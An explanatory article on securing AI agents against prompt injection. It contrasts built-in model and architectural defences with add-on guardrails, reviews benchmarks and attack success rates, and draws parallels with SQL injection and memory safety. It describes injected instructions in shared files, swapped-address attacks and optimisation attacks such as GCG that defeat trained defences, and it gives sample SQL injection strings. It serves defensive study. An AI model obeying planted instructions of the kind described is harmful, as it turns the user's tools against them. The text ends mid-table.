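# Building Security into AI Products versus Adding Defences around Them

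## What is the difference between securing an AI product and securing around it?

An AI product is software that relies on a machine-learning model, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a program that sorts a company's incoming mail. Its maker can build security into the product itself, through how the model learns and how the parts fit together. The maker or a customer can instead leave the product unchanged and attach filters, gateways and monitors to it. Security practitioners call a product *secure by design* when its maker treated security as a requirement from the start of development and takes responsibility for the result. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has said that AI must meet this standard. A product is *secure by default* when it arrives safe, without the customer needing extra settings, purchases or expertise.

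Researchers have tested both approaches against *prompt injection* more than any other attack. An attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. In a *jailbreak*, by contrast, the user supplies the input and tries to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

### Models, agents and tools

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, adds it to the text, and predicts again. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, an article by NCC Group, a security consultancy that tests AI applications by attacking them, describes language models as text completion engines. According to the article, their ability to follow instructions emerged from learning to continue text. Further training makes unwanted behaviour less likely, but the model still works by predicting the next token.

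An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as email, files or a browser, that it can use to act. The model outputs a short structured text that names a function and its arguments. Ordinary program code around the model reads that text, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a final answer.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* places agents somewhere between employees and conventional software. Conventional software is fast but typically follows steps its developers defined in advance. An agent is just as fast, but it can interpret new information, choose among tools and take actions nobody anticipated. An agent may therefore have a valid password or tool connection to a system even though nobody has authorised everything it might do there.

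### The example: a document for Bob

Suppose a user tells an AI office assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the notes from their last meeting. The assistant has tools for reading files and sending email. If nothing goes wrong, it opens the notes, finds that Bob wants the quarterly budget, fetches the file and emails it to him.

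The notes are a shared file, though, and an attacker may have edited them. The attacker could add a line ordering the assistant to forward the salary records to an outside address before doing anything else, which is a plain prompt injection. More subtly, the attacker could replace Bob's address with their own. The notes would then contain no order, and the assistant would do just what the user asked, but the budget would go to the wrong person. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, warns of this second kind of attack, in which false data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the agent obeys no outside instruction.

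### Why the model mixes instructions with data

Once the assistant has opened the notes, the model's input contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the notes in a single sequence of tokens. Developers label each part with a *role tag*, which identifies its source as the system's developer, the user, the model itself or a tool. The tags are also supposed to determine how much authority each part has, so that the model can follow instructions in a user's message but treats a tool's output only as information.

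Models do not reliably respect that ranking. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a passage. They wrapped identical web text in each of the role tags and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. When they applied it to text whose style and tag disagreed, the classifier followed the style, labelling a passage that sounded like a user as the user's, whatever its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The assistant can therefore give a line in the meeting notes some of the user's authority if it sounds like the user.

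Databases had a problem that looks similar, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers cured it with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command beforehand so that the database can treat the visitor's text only as a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models may have no equivalent cure. He reasons that a database processes instructions and data differently, whereas inside a model there is "only ever 'next token'". He calls the model an inherently confusable deputy. A confused deputy is a security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

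Researchers have tried to measure the lack of separation between instructions and data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines separation for models that answer a single request and offers a practical way to measure it without access to a model's internals. *ASIDE* (2025) uses this measure and explains the procedure. The tester takes one of 9,160 pairs of an instruction and a text to apply it to, then inserts an unrelated instruction, called a probe, into either the instruction or the text. A model scores well if it carries out the probe in the instruction and ignores it in the text. For example, it should answer a question about the capital of France when the question is in the user's instruction, but not when it is in the text.

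Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the models of that time kept no usable separation, and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably produced one. Newer models resist many standard injections, but Ye and colleagues suspect that much of this resistance comes from memorising attacks seen in training. A model may refuse to send a file of passwords because the request resembles those attacks, without detecting that it came from a web page. Such a refusal gives little protection against new kinds of attack.

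Perfect separation would also make agents less useful, because part of their value comes from acting on what they find, such as a link worth following or the manual for an unfamiliar tool. For example, the agent cannot send Bob's document until it gets the recipient from the notes.

### Where a defence can sit

The developer can start by training the model on examples in which tool results contain orders, rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. This is a *model-level defence*. It may well stop the assistant from forwarding the salary records, but it does nothing about the swapped address, because that attack contains no order for the assistant to resist.

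An *architectural defence* is a limit built into the product's structure that applies regardless of what the model outputs. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In one of them, plan-then-execute, the model writes its list of steps from the user's request alone: open the notes, fetch one document, send one email. The model sees the notes only after writing the list, and the surrounding program holds it to those steps. An order in the notes to send a second email fails because the list has only one. The swapped address still gets through because the plan takes the recipient from the notes, and an attacker could change the document's name in the same way.

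To catch those edits, the product must limit the contents of an action as well as its type. The maker might program the assistant to email only people in the company directory, or to show the user the recipient and the attachment before sending anything. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions when asked to confirm them. The maker could also use *information-flow control*, which labels data by source and sensitivity and restricts where labelled data may go. The assistant could then never send a confidential file to an address that came from an untrusted file. CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich, enforces such rules in a purpose-built agent.

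Unlike the measures described so far, an *add-on defence* does not require the maker's cooperation. It is a filter, gateway or monitor that a company can attach to a finished product and remove without redesigning it. The most common type of filter is a *guardrail*, usually itself a model, which inspects inputs, outputs or tool calls and blocks those it classifies as harmful. For example, a guardrail might scan the meeting notes before the assistant reads them. A gateway could stand between the assistant and the mail server, and a monitor could record each tool call and raise an alarm. The scan has a fair chance of catching an instruction to forward salary records, but it has much less evidence of an attack when the only change is one ordinary-looking address in place of another.

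### Two distinctions

A defence is either part of the product or added around it. Some defences of each kind work by recognising attacks, and others by restricting what the system can do.

| | Recognises attacks | Restricts actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Built in** | The developer trains the model to ignore orders in the meeting notes | The product fixes the assistant's steps before the model reads the notes |
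| **Added on** | A guardrail scans the notes and blocks text it judges to be an injection | A policy check between the finished assistant and its email tool refuses recipients outside the company |

The columns differ in how the defences fail. A recogniser has to judge each new text correctly, so an attacker succeeds by finding one wording that it misjudges. A restriction works regardless of wording, but it fails when the policy is too loose, as with the plan that left the recipient open, or when the attacker finds a route that the policy does not cover. A policy that is too tight can also block legitimate actions, such as sending Bob the budget when he works for another firm.

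A defence's column depends on how it reaches a decision, not on where it sits in the system. A guardrail that uses a second model to judge whether an outgoing email looks suspicious sits in the same place as a policy check would, but it is still a recogniser, and crafted input can deceive the second model too. The top-left cell is a slightly rough fit, because a model could in principle resist an attack by correctly identifying where a passage came from, without recognising the attack itself. Even then, security would still depend on how the model reads a text.

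### Why the labels cause confusion

A defence can be part of an AI *product* without being part of the *model*. Readers can easily confuse the two because much of the technical literature sorts defences by whether they lie inside or outside the model. The *reference monitor*, for example, is a component outside the model that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and puts the reference monitor in the small trusted core that everything else depends on. A maker who ships a product with such a core has built security in without changing the model.

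A customer can sometimes buy restrictions on an agent's actions as an add-on instead of rebuilding the agent. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven systems that control an agent from outside its model and recorded whether each would fit an unmodified agent. Four of them, including CaMeL, would not, because they need a new planner or a rewritten agent. One fits in part, and two fit without changes. One of those two is *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a policy check that sits between an agent and its tools and leaves the agent's internals alone. The comparison relies on what each system's developers report, and it comes from a security vendor whose paper has not been peer reviewed.

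Published classifications add to the confusion because they group the same defences differently. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use "system-level" for every defence in the application around the model, including both guardrails and isolation, although they stress that only isolation can offer a guarantee. Narisetty and colleagues group guardrails with model training as "in-band" defences, which operate on the model or on the channel under attack, and contrast both with "out-of-band" policy enforcement. NCC Group, in a follow-up article, describes guardrails as an attempt to patch "within" the model. An ordinary input filter is therefore system-level, in-band or inside the model, depending on the author. Readers who see a claim that system-level defences work, or that they don't, need to check which defences the author means.

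### NCC Group's complaint

NCC Group says its testers regularly encounter organisations that confuse content filtering with secure design, and that this confusion leads to severe vulnerabilities in live products. The typical faulty application gives a single model access to every function in every context. The team then relies on guardrails to control the model's behaviour instead of keeping untrusted text away from the dangerous functions.

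In the talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler (2025), who heads NCC Group's AI security practice, imagines that the engineers of the early web had answered every threat with a web application firewall, a filter that screens traffic to a website for known kinds of attack, and had never learned to write secure websites. He considers these firewalls worth having as a second layer of defence, and thinks the same of guardrails. His example of a badly designed product is an assistant that can both check the weather and buy things. If a weather service reports a sunny day and also tells the assistant to buy a hundred copies of a book, nothing in the design prevents the purchase.

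The remedy is a strict version of *least privilege*, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. NCC Group would trust a model only as much as the least trusted text in its input. A model that has read public product reviews would get no more permissions than an anonymous reviewer.

Without exceptions, this separation would make the request about Bob impossible, since the model that reads the notes could not send email and the model that sends email could not see the notes. In a follow-up article, NCC Group proposes letting values of a safe type, but not untrusted text, pass between the two. The model that reads the notes could return only a choice from the user's own contact list, and ordinary code would check that the choice is on the list. An attacker who controls the notes could still misdirect the budget to another of the user's contacts, but not to a stranger.

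The complaint should be treated with some caution as evidence, because NCC Group sells security assessments and refers to dozens of applications without publishing how many had which fault. Brauchler also claims that the firm's patterns "completely mitigate" injection attacks. This is hard to reconcile with the follow-up article, which acknowledges that an attacker who reaches the central, trusted model can take over everything it manages. However, advice from David C, a government adviser, supports Brauchler's main point. David C tells designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that constrain what a system does, and to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. The habit seems to persist, as Underhill (2026), in *RSAC 2026*, reports that Brauchler raised the same concern the following spring.

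### How researchers measure a defence

*Attack success rate* is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. *Utility* is the share of legitimate tasks that a system completes. Neither figure means much alone. For example, an assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no legitimate tasks.

Many of the results on agents come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that pairs 97 tasks in office work, team messaging, travel booking and banking with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. After each case, ordinary code inspects the simulated inbox or bank account to check whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. The benchmark does not use a language model as judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. It measures utility both as the share of tasks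 solved when nobody is attacking and as the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.

A low attack success rate can reflect a weak agent. Debenedetti and colleagues found the more capable models of 2024 easier to attack, perhaps because a weaker model often fails to complete the attacker's task even after the injection has worked. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small open model on some of the office tasks, and no attack succeeded, with or without a defence.

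An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 5% per attempt, ten attempts give an attacker a 40% chance. Real attempts are not independent, but someone who can edit the meeting notes every day is still more likely to succeed than someone with only one attempt.

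Who chooses the attacks matters most when testing a defence. A fixed list tests a defence against attacks that predate it, and it is easy to build a defence that beats the list. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Narisetty and colleagues describe an adaptive attacker who controls at least one source of untrusted text, knows how the system and its defences work, and can revise the text and try again. This attacker cannot alter the model's parameters or the component that enforces the policy.

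*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its attacks, tested the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro with and without a filter called PIGuard. With no defence, fewer than 10% of the attacks from a fixed set succeeded. PIGuard cut that to 0.0%, but utility dropped from 89.5% to 54.4%. The attacks that AutoDojo generated then succeeded 8.2% of the time against the filtered model, more often than the fixed attacks had without the filter.

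## Did building security in work better for ordinary software?

Most figures on AI agents come from recent benchmarks, but ordinary software has decades of field data, because its developers had to choose between repairing a product and filtering its inputs long before language models existed. The best evidence concerns SQL injection, cross-site scripting and memory errors. Developers first fought these flaws by detecting attacks and hunting for bugs. Where they later changed their programming tools to make the flaws hard to write, the flaws became much rarer. Nearly all the measurements come from Google, though, and none comes from a controlled experiment.

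### SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs ask databases for records. Suppose a shop's website lets staff look up customers by surname. A careless developer builds the query by joining whatever the visitor types to a fixed piece of SQL:

```
"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = '" + input + "'"
```

If someone types Patel, the database receives a harmless request for customers of that name. If someone types `' OR '1'='1`, it receives this:

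```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The first quotation mark in the input ends the surname early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since '1' always equals '1', the condition is true for every row, and the database returns the whole customer list.

Blocking suspicious input is an unreliable defence because the filter's author has to anticipate every way of writing a condition that is always true, and SQL allows infinitely many. A filter that looks for `1'='1` misses `2'='2`. One that looks for the letters "or" also rejects a customer named Ortega. One that blocks every quotation mark rejects O'Brien, and it still doesn't protect a field for order numbers, where the developer's query doesn't put quotation marks around the input. An attacker can type `4071 OR 1=1` there and get every order.

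A parameterised query makes this guessing unnecessary. The developer writes the command with a placeholder where the value will go:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?
```

The database parses this first and establishes that the command has one condition, which compares the surname with a single value. It processes the visitor's text only afterwards, so the text can't change the command. If the text is `' OR '1'='1`, the database searches for a customer with that surname and finds none, while a search for O'Brien works normally. None of this involves detecting an attack.

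Malwarebytes, a security company, dates the first documented SQL injection to 1998. According to David C, the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had any protection. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches and leaks, and he says SQL injection is now rare in websites. Malwarebytes says it still occurs. Neither gives counts, so the evidence for the decline is mostly expert judgement.

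Parameterised queries also don't help a developer who forgets to use them. Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, told a podcast from OpenSSF (2024), an open-source security foundation, that injection flaws are common because the programming interface accepts any string and the developer has to assemble that string safely. His interviewer had just named web application firewalls and input validation as measures the industry had already tried.

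*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) calls an operation risky when it is safe only if some condition holds at the time it runs. Running a SQL query is risky because the query must contain no untrusted text. In Kern's example, a function fetches products from a database and lets its caller supply part of the query. All code that calls the function must then keep untrusted text out, and in a large program no developer can see all of those places at once.

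Kern's remedy is to enclose each risky operation in a small module that callers cannot misuse, and to forbid its direct use everywhere else. Experts then need to review only the module, and the language's type checker checks the rest of the code. Kern reports that Google has nearly eliminated SQL injection and cross-site scripting in this way.

### Cross-site scripting at Google

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is the same kind of mistake in a web page. Wang, Bangert and Kern's *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* describes a search page that repeats the visitor's keyword. The page takes the keyword from the link and inserts it as HTML, the markup that makes up web pages. An attacker can post a link whose keyword is HTML containing a script. When a victim clicks the link, the script runs with the website's authority and can send the victim's cookies for that site to the attacker.

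Filters were also an early defence for ordinary software. Wang and colleagues object that XSS filters and web application firewalls block only known categories of attack and have subtle security problems of their own. Google instead changed its compilers. From early 2018, they rejected any JavaScript code in the company that directly used browser functions that can turn text into running code. Developers had to use replacement functions that accept only values of special types, which only library functions that clean or check the text can create. Code that passes raw input to a replacement function doesn't compile.

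The check has gaps. JavaScript's type systems are imperfect, and a developer can deliberately evade the check with a short trick, which Google relies on code review to catch. Some code is also exempt. At the end of 2020, exemptions covered less than 1% of more than a million JavaScript files, and most of the exempt files were old.

Wang and colleagues first looked at one of Google's most actively developed web applications. They counted ten reported flaws of the type the check targets in the year before the team adopted it, two during the year of adoption, and one in the year after. These numbers are small and come from a single pioneering team, and there was no comparable product without the check to measure them against. The team also cleaned up its code during the year of adoption, which might have removed some flaws anyway.

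The company-wide figures are more informative. This type of XSS made up a steadily falling share of the serious vulnerabilities that outsiders reported to Google. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other security measures from the same period could explain the fall. But they also found that a growing proportion of the remaining flaws came from old code that didn't use the safe functions, even though the amount of exempt code was shrinking. An unrelated measure that protected all of Google's pages equally should have improved old and new code together, so the difference between them is the best reason to credit the compiler check.

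*Secure by Design* (Dworken and Weichselbaum, 2025) found that reports of XSS at Google had fallen by more than a factor of ten, although the company had more web applications and paid larger rewards for reports. Hundreds of applications used the company's most secure web frameworks, and together they had fewer than one XSS report a year over three years.

It is hard to say which part of the design achieved this. Besides the compiler check, the frameworks switch on protections that work while the page is running. A content security policy limits which scripts the browser may run, and a browser feature called Trusted Types makes the browser reject raw text in dangerous functions. An attacker would have to get past all of these. They all come with the framework and restrict what a page can do, so the result supports built-in restrictions as a group, but it can't show how well the compiler check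 would have done alone.

The burden on developers was modest. Wang and colleagues counted fewer than eight requests for exemptions a week in the first months of large-scale adoption at Google, which had tens of thousands of engineers. But the company had unusual advantages, including a single shared code repository, mandatory code review and one set of build tools for everyone. A firm without these would find adoption harder, and a customer who buys finished software can't make the change at all.

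### Memory errors in Android

A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory that it should not touch. If a program written in C tries to read the fiftieth entry in a list of 42, C doesn't prevent it, and the program reads whatever lies beyond the list. An attacker who can trigger such an error may be able to steal data or run their own code. Memory-safe languages prevent these errors. Java and Rust, for example, check that an entry exists before fetching it.

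The Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019 and mostly left its old C and C++ code in place. The results appear in posts by Google (2022, 2024) and Vander Stoep (*Rust in Android*, 2025).

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
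| 2025 | no count given | below 20% |

People usually quote memory errors' share of all vulnerabilities, but this overstates the improvement because the share also falls when other kinds of vulnerability become more common. Dividing the counts of memory errors by their shares gives a total of about 293 vulnerabilities in 2019 and 236 in 2022. Vulnerabilities with other causes therefore roughly doubled, from about 70 to about 150. If they had stayed at 70, memory errors would still have made up 55% of the total in 2022. The count of memory errors is better evidence. It fell by 62% in three years and, if the projection for 2024 was right, by about 84% in five, although it rose slightly in 2023, a year with unusually many reports.

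Android was also safer in 2022 than the total suggests, because memory errors tend to be the most dangerous vulnerabilities. They accounted for 36% of that year's vulnerabilities but 86% of those rated critical and 89% of those that were remotely exploitable. Logic mistakes, which memory-safe languages do much less to prevent, made up more of what remained. They usually give an attacker access to something specific rather than control of a whole process.

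The number fell quickly even though most of the code was still in unsafe languages. Google attributes this to the age of the code. Vulnerabilities are mostly in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in older code. If the average vulnerability lasts λ years, about e^(−t/λ) of them remain after t years. Google's simulation uses an average of 2.5 years, so five-year-old code has e^(−2), or about 14%, of the vulnerabilities it had when new. Data from other open-source projects imply a slower decline, with about 29% remaining after five years.

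Safe languages therefore stopped developers from adding memory errors, while conventional testing, outside reports and patches removed existing ones. Without the change of language, new code would have kept introducing errors as people fixed the old ones.

Google cautions in its 2022 post that correlation isn't necessarily causation and that other factors may have contributed. Over the same years, the team improved its automated testing and hardened the memory allocator, the component that hands out memory to programs, making many errors harder to exploit. But Google argues that other projects adopted similar tools without a comparable shift, and that memory errors had made up more than 65% of vulnerabilities across the industry for over a decade. This comparison is reasonable but informal. The figures also count only vulnerabilities that people found and reported, so a change in what researchers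 look for would affect them.

Vander Stoep reports one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ was about 1,000 per million. The exact ratio is unreliable because it depends on a single case and the older code has had many more years of scrutiny, but these problems are unlikely to explain much of such a large gap.

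The single case also shows why Android kept its other defences. The flaw was in a library for image files, in one of the sections where Rust lets developers turn off some of its checks. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such sections, which an operating system can't avoid entirely. The team fixed the flaw before release, and found that the hardened allocator would have made it impossible to exploit anyway. The allocator places forbidden regions next to certain blocks of memory, so a program that runs past the end of a block crashes without the allocator having to recognise an attack.

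Vander Stoep also disputes that prevention slows developers down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and the team reversed medium and large ones about a quarter as often. He limited the comparison to Google's own Android developers and to changes of similar size. Teams may still have chosen Rust for projects that were easier to get right.

### Grossman's case for bolting security on

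Grossman (2026), in *AI Security will be Bolted On*, draws a different conclusion from much the same history. Writing for Root Evidence, a security company, he calls secure by design "reasonable advice" with significant limits. His main premise is that nobody can defend against an undiscovered attack technique. He lists ten techniques, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting and several memory attacks, and says that the creators of the underlying technologies anticipated none of them. He doesn't consider them careless, because the research did not exist yet.

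Grossman expects the same for AI. Defenders have no complete list of attacks on it, so they will guess, and many of their guesses will be wrong. They will learn which attacks matter from research, incidents and breaches after release. He also argues that companies can't spend the same money on both theoretical risks and whatever actually causes losses. He concludes that some AI security will inevitably be bolted on.

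Grossman is right about the order of events, but the structural fixes came late too. Google made its XSS check mandatory about two decades after the attack first appeared, and Android adopted Rust when it already had a huge amount of C and C++ code. The work continues. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* describes how Google added a Rust component to the phone's modem firmware, which contains tens of megabytes of executable C and C++ code. The component arrived late, but it is as much a part of the product as the code around it. Grossman's phrase "bolted on" covers both defences that developers add late and defences that sit outside the product. His argument shows that many defences will be late, but it gives no reason to put them outside the product.

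A designer can also prevent an attack without foreseeing it. Seven of Grossman's ten techniques are memory errors or ways of exploiting them. They generally start with a program accessing memory it shouldn't, though what the attacker does next varies a great deal. A language that prevents such access blocks these techniques and any that attackers later build on the same errors. A filter, in contrast, needs an update whenever someone invents a technique it doesn't recognise.

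Still, somebody first has to discover which operations are dangerous, and for a new technology that may take years. Companies already selling products need some protection in the meantime, and filters and monitors are often all they can add quickly. Dworken and Weichselbaum, of Google's web security team, also describe security as a moving target. When their team finds a new kind of attack, it designs a protection, switches it on by default in the framework and then applies it to existing services. This is the fast adaptation that Grossman recommends, but it happens inside the product.

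A team that starts with the safe functions, though, avoids having to clean up old code later. The product that Wang and colleagues studied had a few tens of developers working on its interface, and they needed roughly a year to do most of that cleanup.

Grossman's practical advice is closer to secure by design than his title suggests. He wants defenders to focus on the places where AI can take actions, reach sensitive data or trigger other systems, and to monitor and "constrain them aggressively". A company can limit what an AI system can do without knowing the next attack, but it does need to know which actions would cause harm, and it can usually work that out before release.

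### Where the analogy breaks

For all three flaws, developers found a way to enforce a boundary that the technology already contained. SQL has a grammar, so a database can work out which parts of a query are commands and which are values before it receives any user input. Browser specifications show which functions run code, and a list in memory has a definite length.

David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because natural language has no such grammar and a language model has no separate channel for data. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The developer would like to insert the CV purely as data, as a parameterised query does, but the model could treat any text it is given as an instruction.

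Researchers have tried to supply the missing boundary between instructions and data by detecting injections, training models to give instructions priority over data, and marking which parts of the input are data. David C thinks all of these impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't inherently have one. He is especially wary of blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in infinitely many ways. SQL filters had a similar weakness, but parameterised queries eventually allowed developers to stop relying on them.

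David C prefers the comparison with the confused deputy, a problem that ordinary software can solve. Suppose an office print server can read every file on the network, and an employee asks it to print one they aren't allowed to open. If the server uses its own permissions, the employee gets the file. The maker can fix this by having the server check the employee's permissions instead. A language model can't reliably do the same, because it may be unable to tell whether an instruction came from its user or from a document it read for the user. He therefore argues that developers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

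David C therefore advises designers to work out the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools, since a successful injection may amount to that. He also endorses a rule much like NCC Group's, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. He fears that companies will otherwise repeat what happened with SQL injection, and build AI into most of their applications before they have dealt with prompt injection.

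He bases his argument on how current models work, and says only that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never have a complete fix. That allows for future models that separate instructions from data much better than today's. Even perfect separation would not stop every attack on an agent. A parameterised query protects the structure of a command, but it does not check whether a value is true or whether the visitor is entitled to the answer. Someone who types another customer's surname into the shop's search box gets that customer's record unless the application checks permissions separately. Similarly, separating instructions from data would not catch the swapped address in the meeting notes about Bob, because the address is a false value.

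## Can resistance to attack be trained into the model?

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, and by 2026 the best models had become much harder to hijack. But training only makes a model tend to ignore them, unlike a parameterised query, which gives a database a fixed rule for treating input as data. How far a product can rely on that tendency depends on the model, the agent's work and how many times an attacker can try.

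### How developers train resistance

OpenAI proposed a ranking called the *instruction hierarchy* in 2024. The system message, in which a product's developer sets the model's task and limits, ranks highest. The user's messages come next, and third-party text, such as web pages and tool results, ranks lowest. Training teaches the model to rank instructions by their role tags and follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict.

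In some training examples, a lower-ranked instruction is compatible with the higher-ranked ones, and the model learns to follow it. For instance, a shop's system message might tell the model to answer questions about orders, and the user might ask for answers in Spanish. In other examples, the instructions conflict. The user might ask for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the developer trains the model to respond as if that instruction were absent. A model trained only on conflicts might learn to ignore all lower-ranked text.

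StruQ comes closer to the parameterised query. Ordinary code puts the request and the data into separate fields and marks each field with reserved tokens. It also deletes those tokens wherever they occur in the data, so an attacker can't use them to fake the start of a new request. The developer then takes ordinary training examples and inserts an extra instruction into the data field of some of them, keeping the answer to the original request as the correct output. This trains the model to act only on the request field. Although the code guarantees that the marks are genuine, the model may still follow an instruction in the data field.

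SecAlign shows the model what to avoid as well as what to do. Each training example contains an input with an injection, a preferred response that answers the user's request, and a rejected response that obeys the injection. Training reduces this quantity:

```
loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad)) ] )
```

P is the probability the model currently gives a response, and P₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

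These methods typically use handwritten or template-generated injections, and attackers can invent others, so developers can also train an agent against an automated attacker. An attacking model writes an injection and plants it in a simulated inbox or web page, the agent does its task, and a program checks whether the attack worked. The attacking model gets a reward for each success, so its injections improve. The developer adds the successful injections to the agent's training data and repeats the cycle. The agent still learns only from attacks that the attacking model finds, so it may memorise those attacks, as Ye and colleagues suspect current models do.

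### Attacks on the trained defences

Narisetty and colleagues collect results from researchers who attacked these methods. The instruction hierarchy did badly even against existing attacks not adapted to it. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, obeyed 68% of injections in one test set and 75% in another.

Attacks on StruQ and SecAlign originally had success rates near zero. Researchers then attacked them with GCG, a program that adds a string of tokens to an injection and uses the model's parameters to estimate which changes to the string would make the attacker's desired output more likely. It tries the most promising changes, keeps the best and repeats. The final string is often gibberish. Against StruQ, GCG succeeded about 100% of the time on one test set and 80–100% on the other. Against SecAlign, it succeeded 88% of the time on the first and 46% on the second. A second group used knowledge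 of the models' architecture to reach success rates of up to 85–95% on prompts that had not been used to develop the attack. A larger study tested twelve defences, including a later version of SecAlign, and most of them failed more than 90% of the time.

GCG needs the model's parameters, which an attacker can download for an open model but not for one that a company keeps on its own servers. The results for StruQ and SecAlign are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a commercial assistant. But they do show that neither method created a boundary like SQL's, which holds even when the attacker knows exactly how the database works.

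### One attempt and a hundred

Commercial developers measure their own models with many attempts at each target. One example is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. These were among the best results of the time. Rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%.

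Narisetty and colleagues appear to be mistaken in describing the Opus 4.5 figures as results for coding agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, which describes the model and its tests, gives different figures for coding. With extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before acting, attacks on the coding agent succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. Their figures, for one, ten and a hundred attempts, match Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The benchmark's attacks came from a competition among thousands of expert testers, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on several models.

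If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% after ten attempts (1 − 0.953^10) and about 99% after a hundred (1 − 0.953^100). The measured rates are lower, and the difference is much larger at a hundred attempts than at ten.

This is what happens when some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts quickly break the easy scenarios, and after that most of the remaining attempts go to hard ones. Suppose, as a simple model, that attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and have a 7.5% chance per attempt in the rest. The average chance on the first attempt is still 4.7%, but the later figures come out very close to the measured ones:

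| Attempts | Measured | Same 4.7% chance everywhere | 37% of scenarios immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The good fit doesn't prove that any scenario is immune. If an attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding per attempt, a hundred attempts will usually all fail, but at least one of a thousand will succeed nearly two times in three. Three measurements are too few to distinguish that scenario from one where the attack never works.

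Repetition still helps the attacker, since a hundred attempts raised the chance of success more than thirteenfold. An attacker can also spread attempts over many targets to avoid wasting them on one hard scenario. Sending one injection to each of a hundred companies whose agents resemble those in the benchmark would produce 4.7 successes on average, even if the outcomes are correlated. Anthropic similarly warns that one injection on a public web page could compromise any agent that reads it.

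The test may also overstate the danger to a single company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that they are more likely to be detected if they try repeatedly.

### What developers measured in 2026

Anthropic had stopped using the Agent Red Teaming benchmark by the time it released Opus 5 in July 2026, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. It now relies more on adaptive tests. It tests coding and computer use (operating a graphical interface) with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Professional testers carry out the attacks used to test browsing.

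The table shows results with extended thinking. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Test | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with add-on filters | Sonnet 5 alone | Mythos 5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
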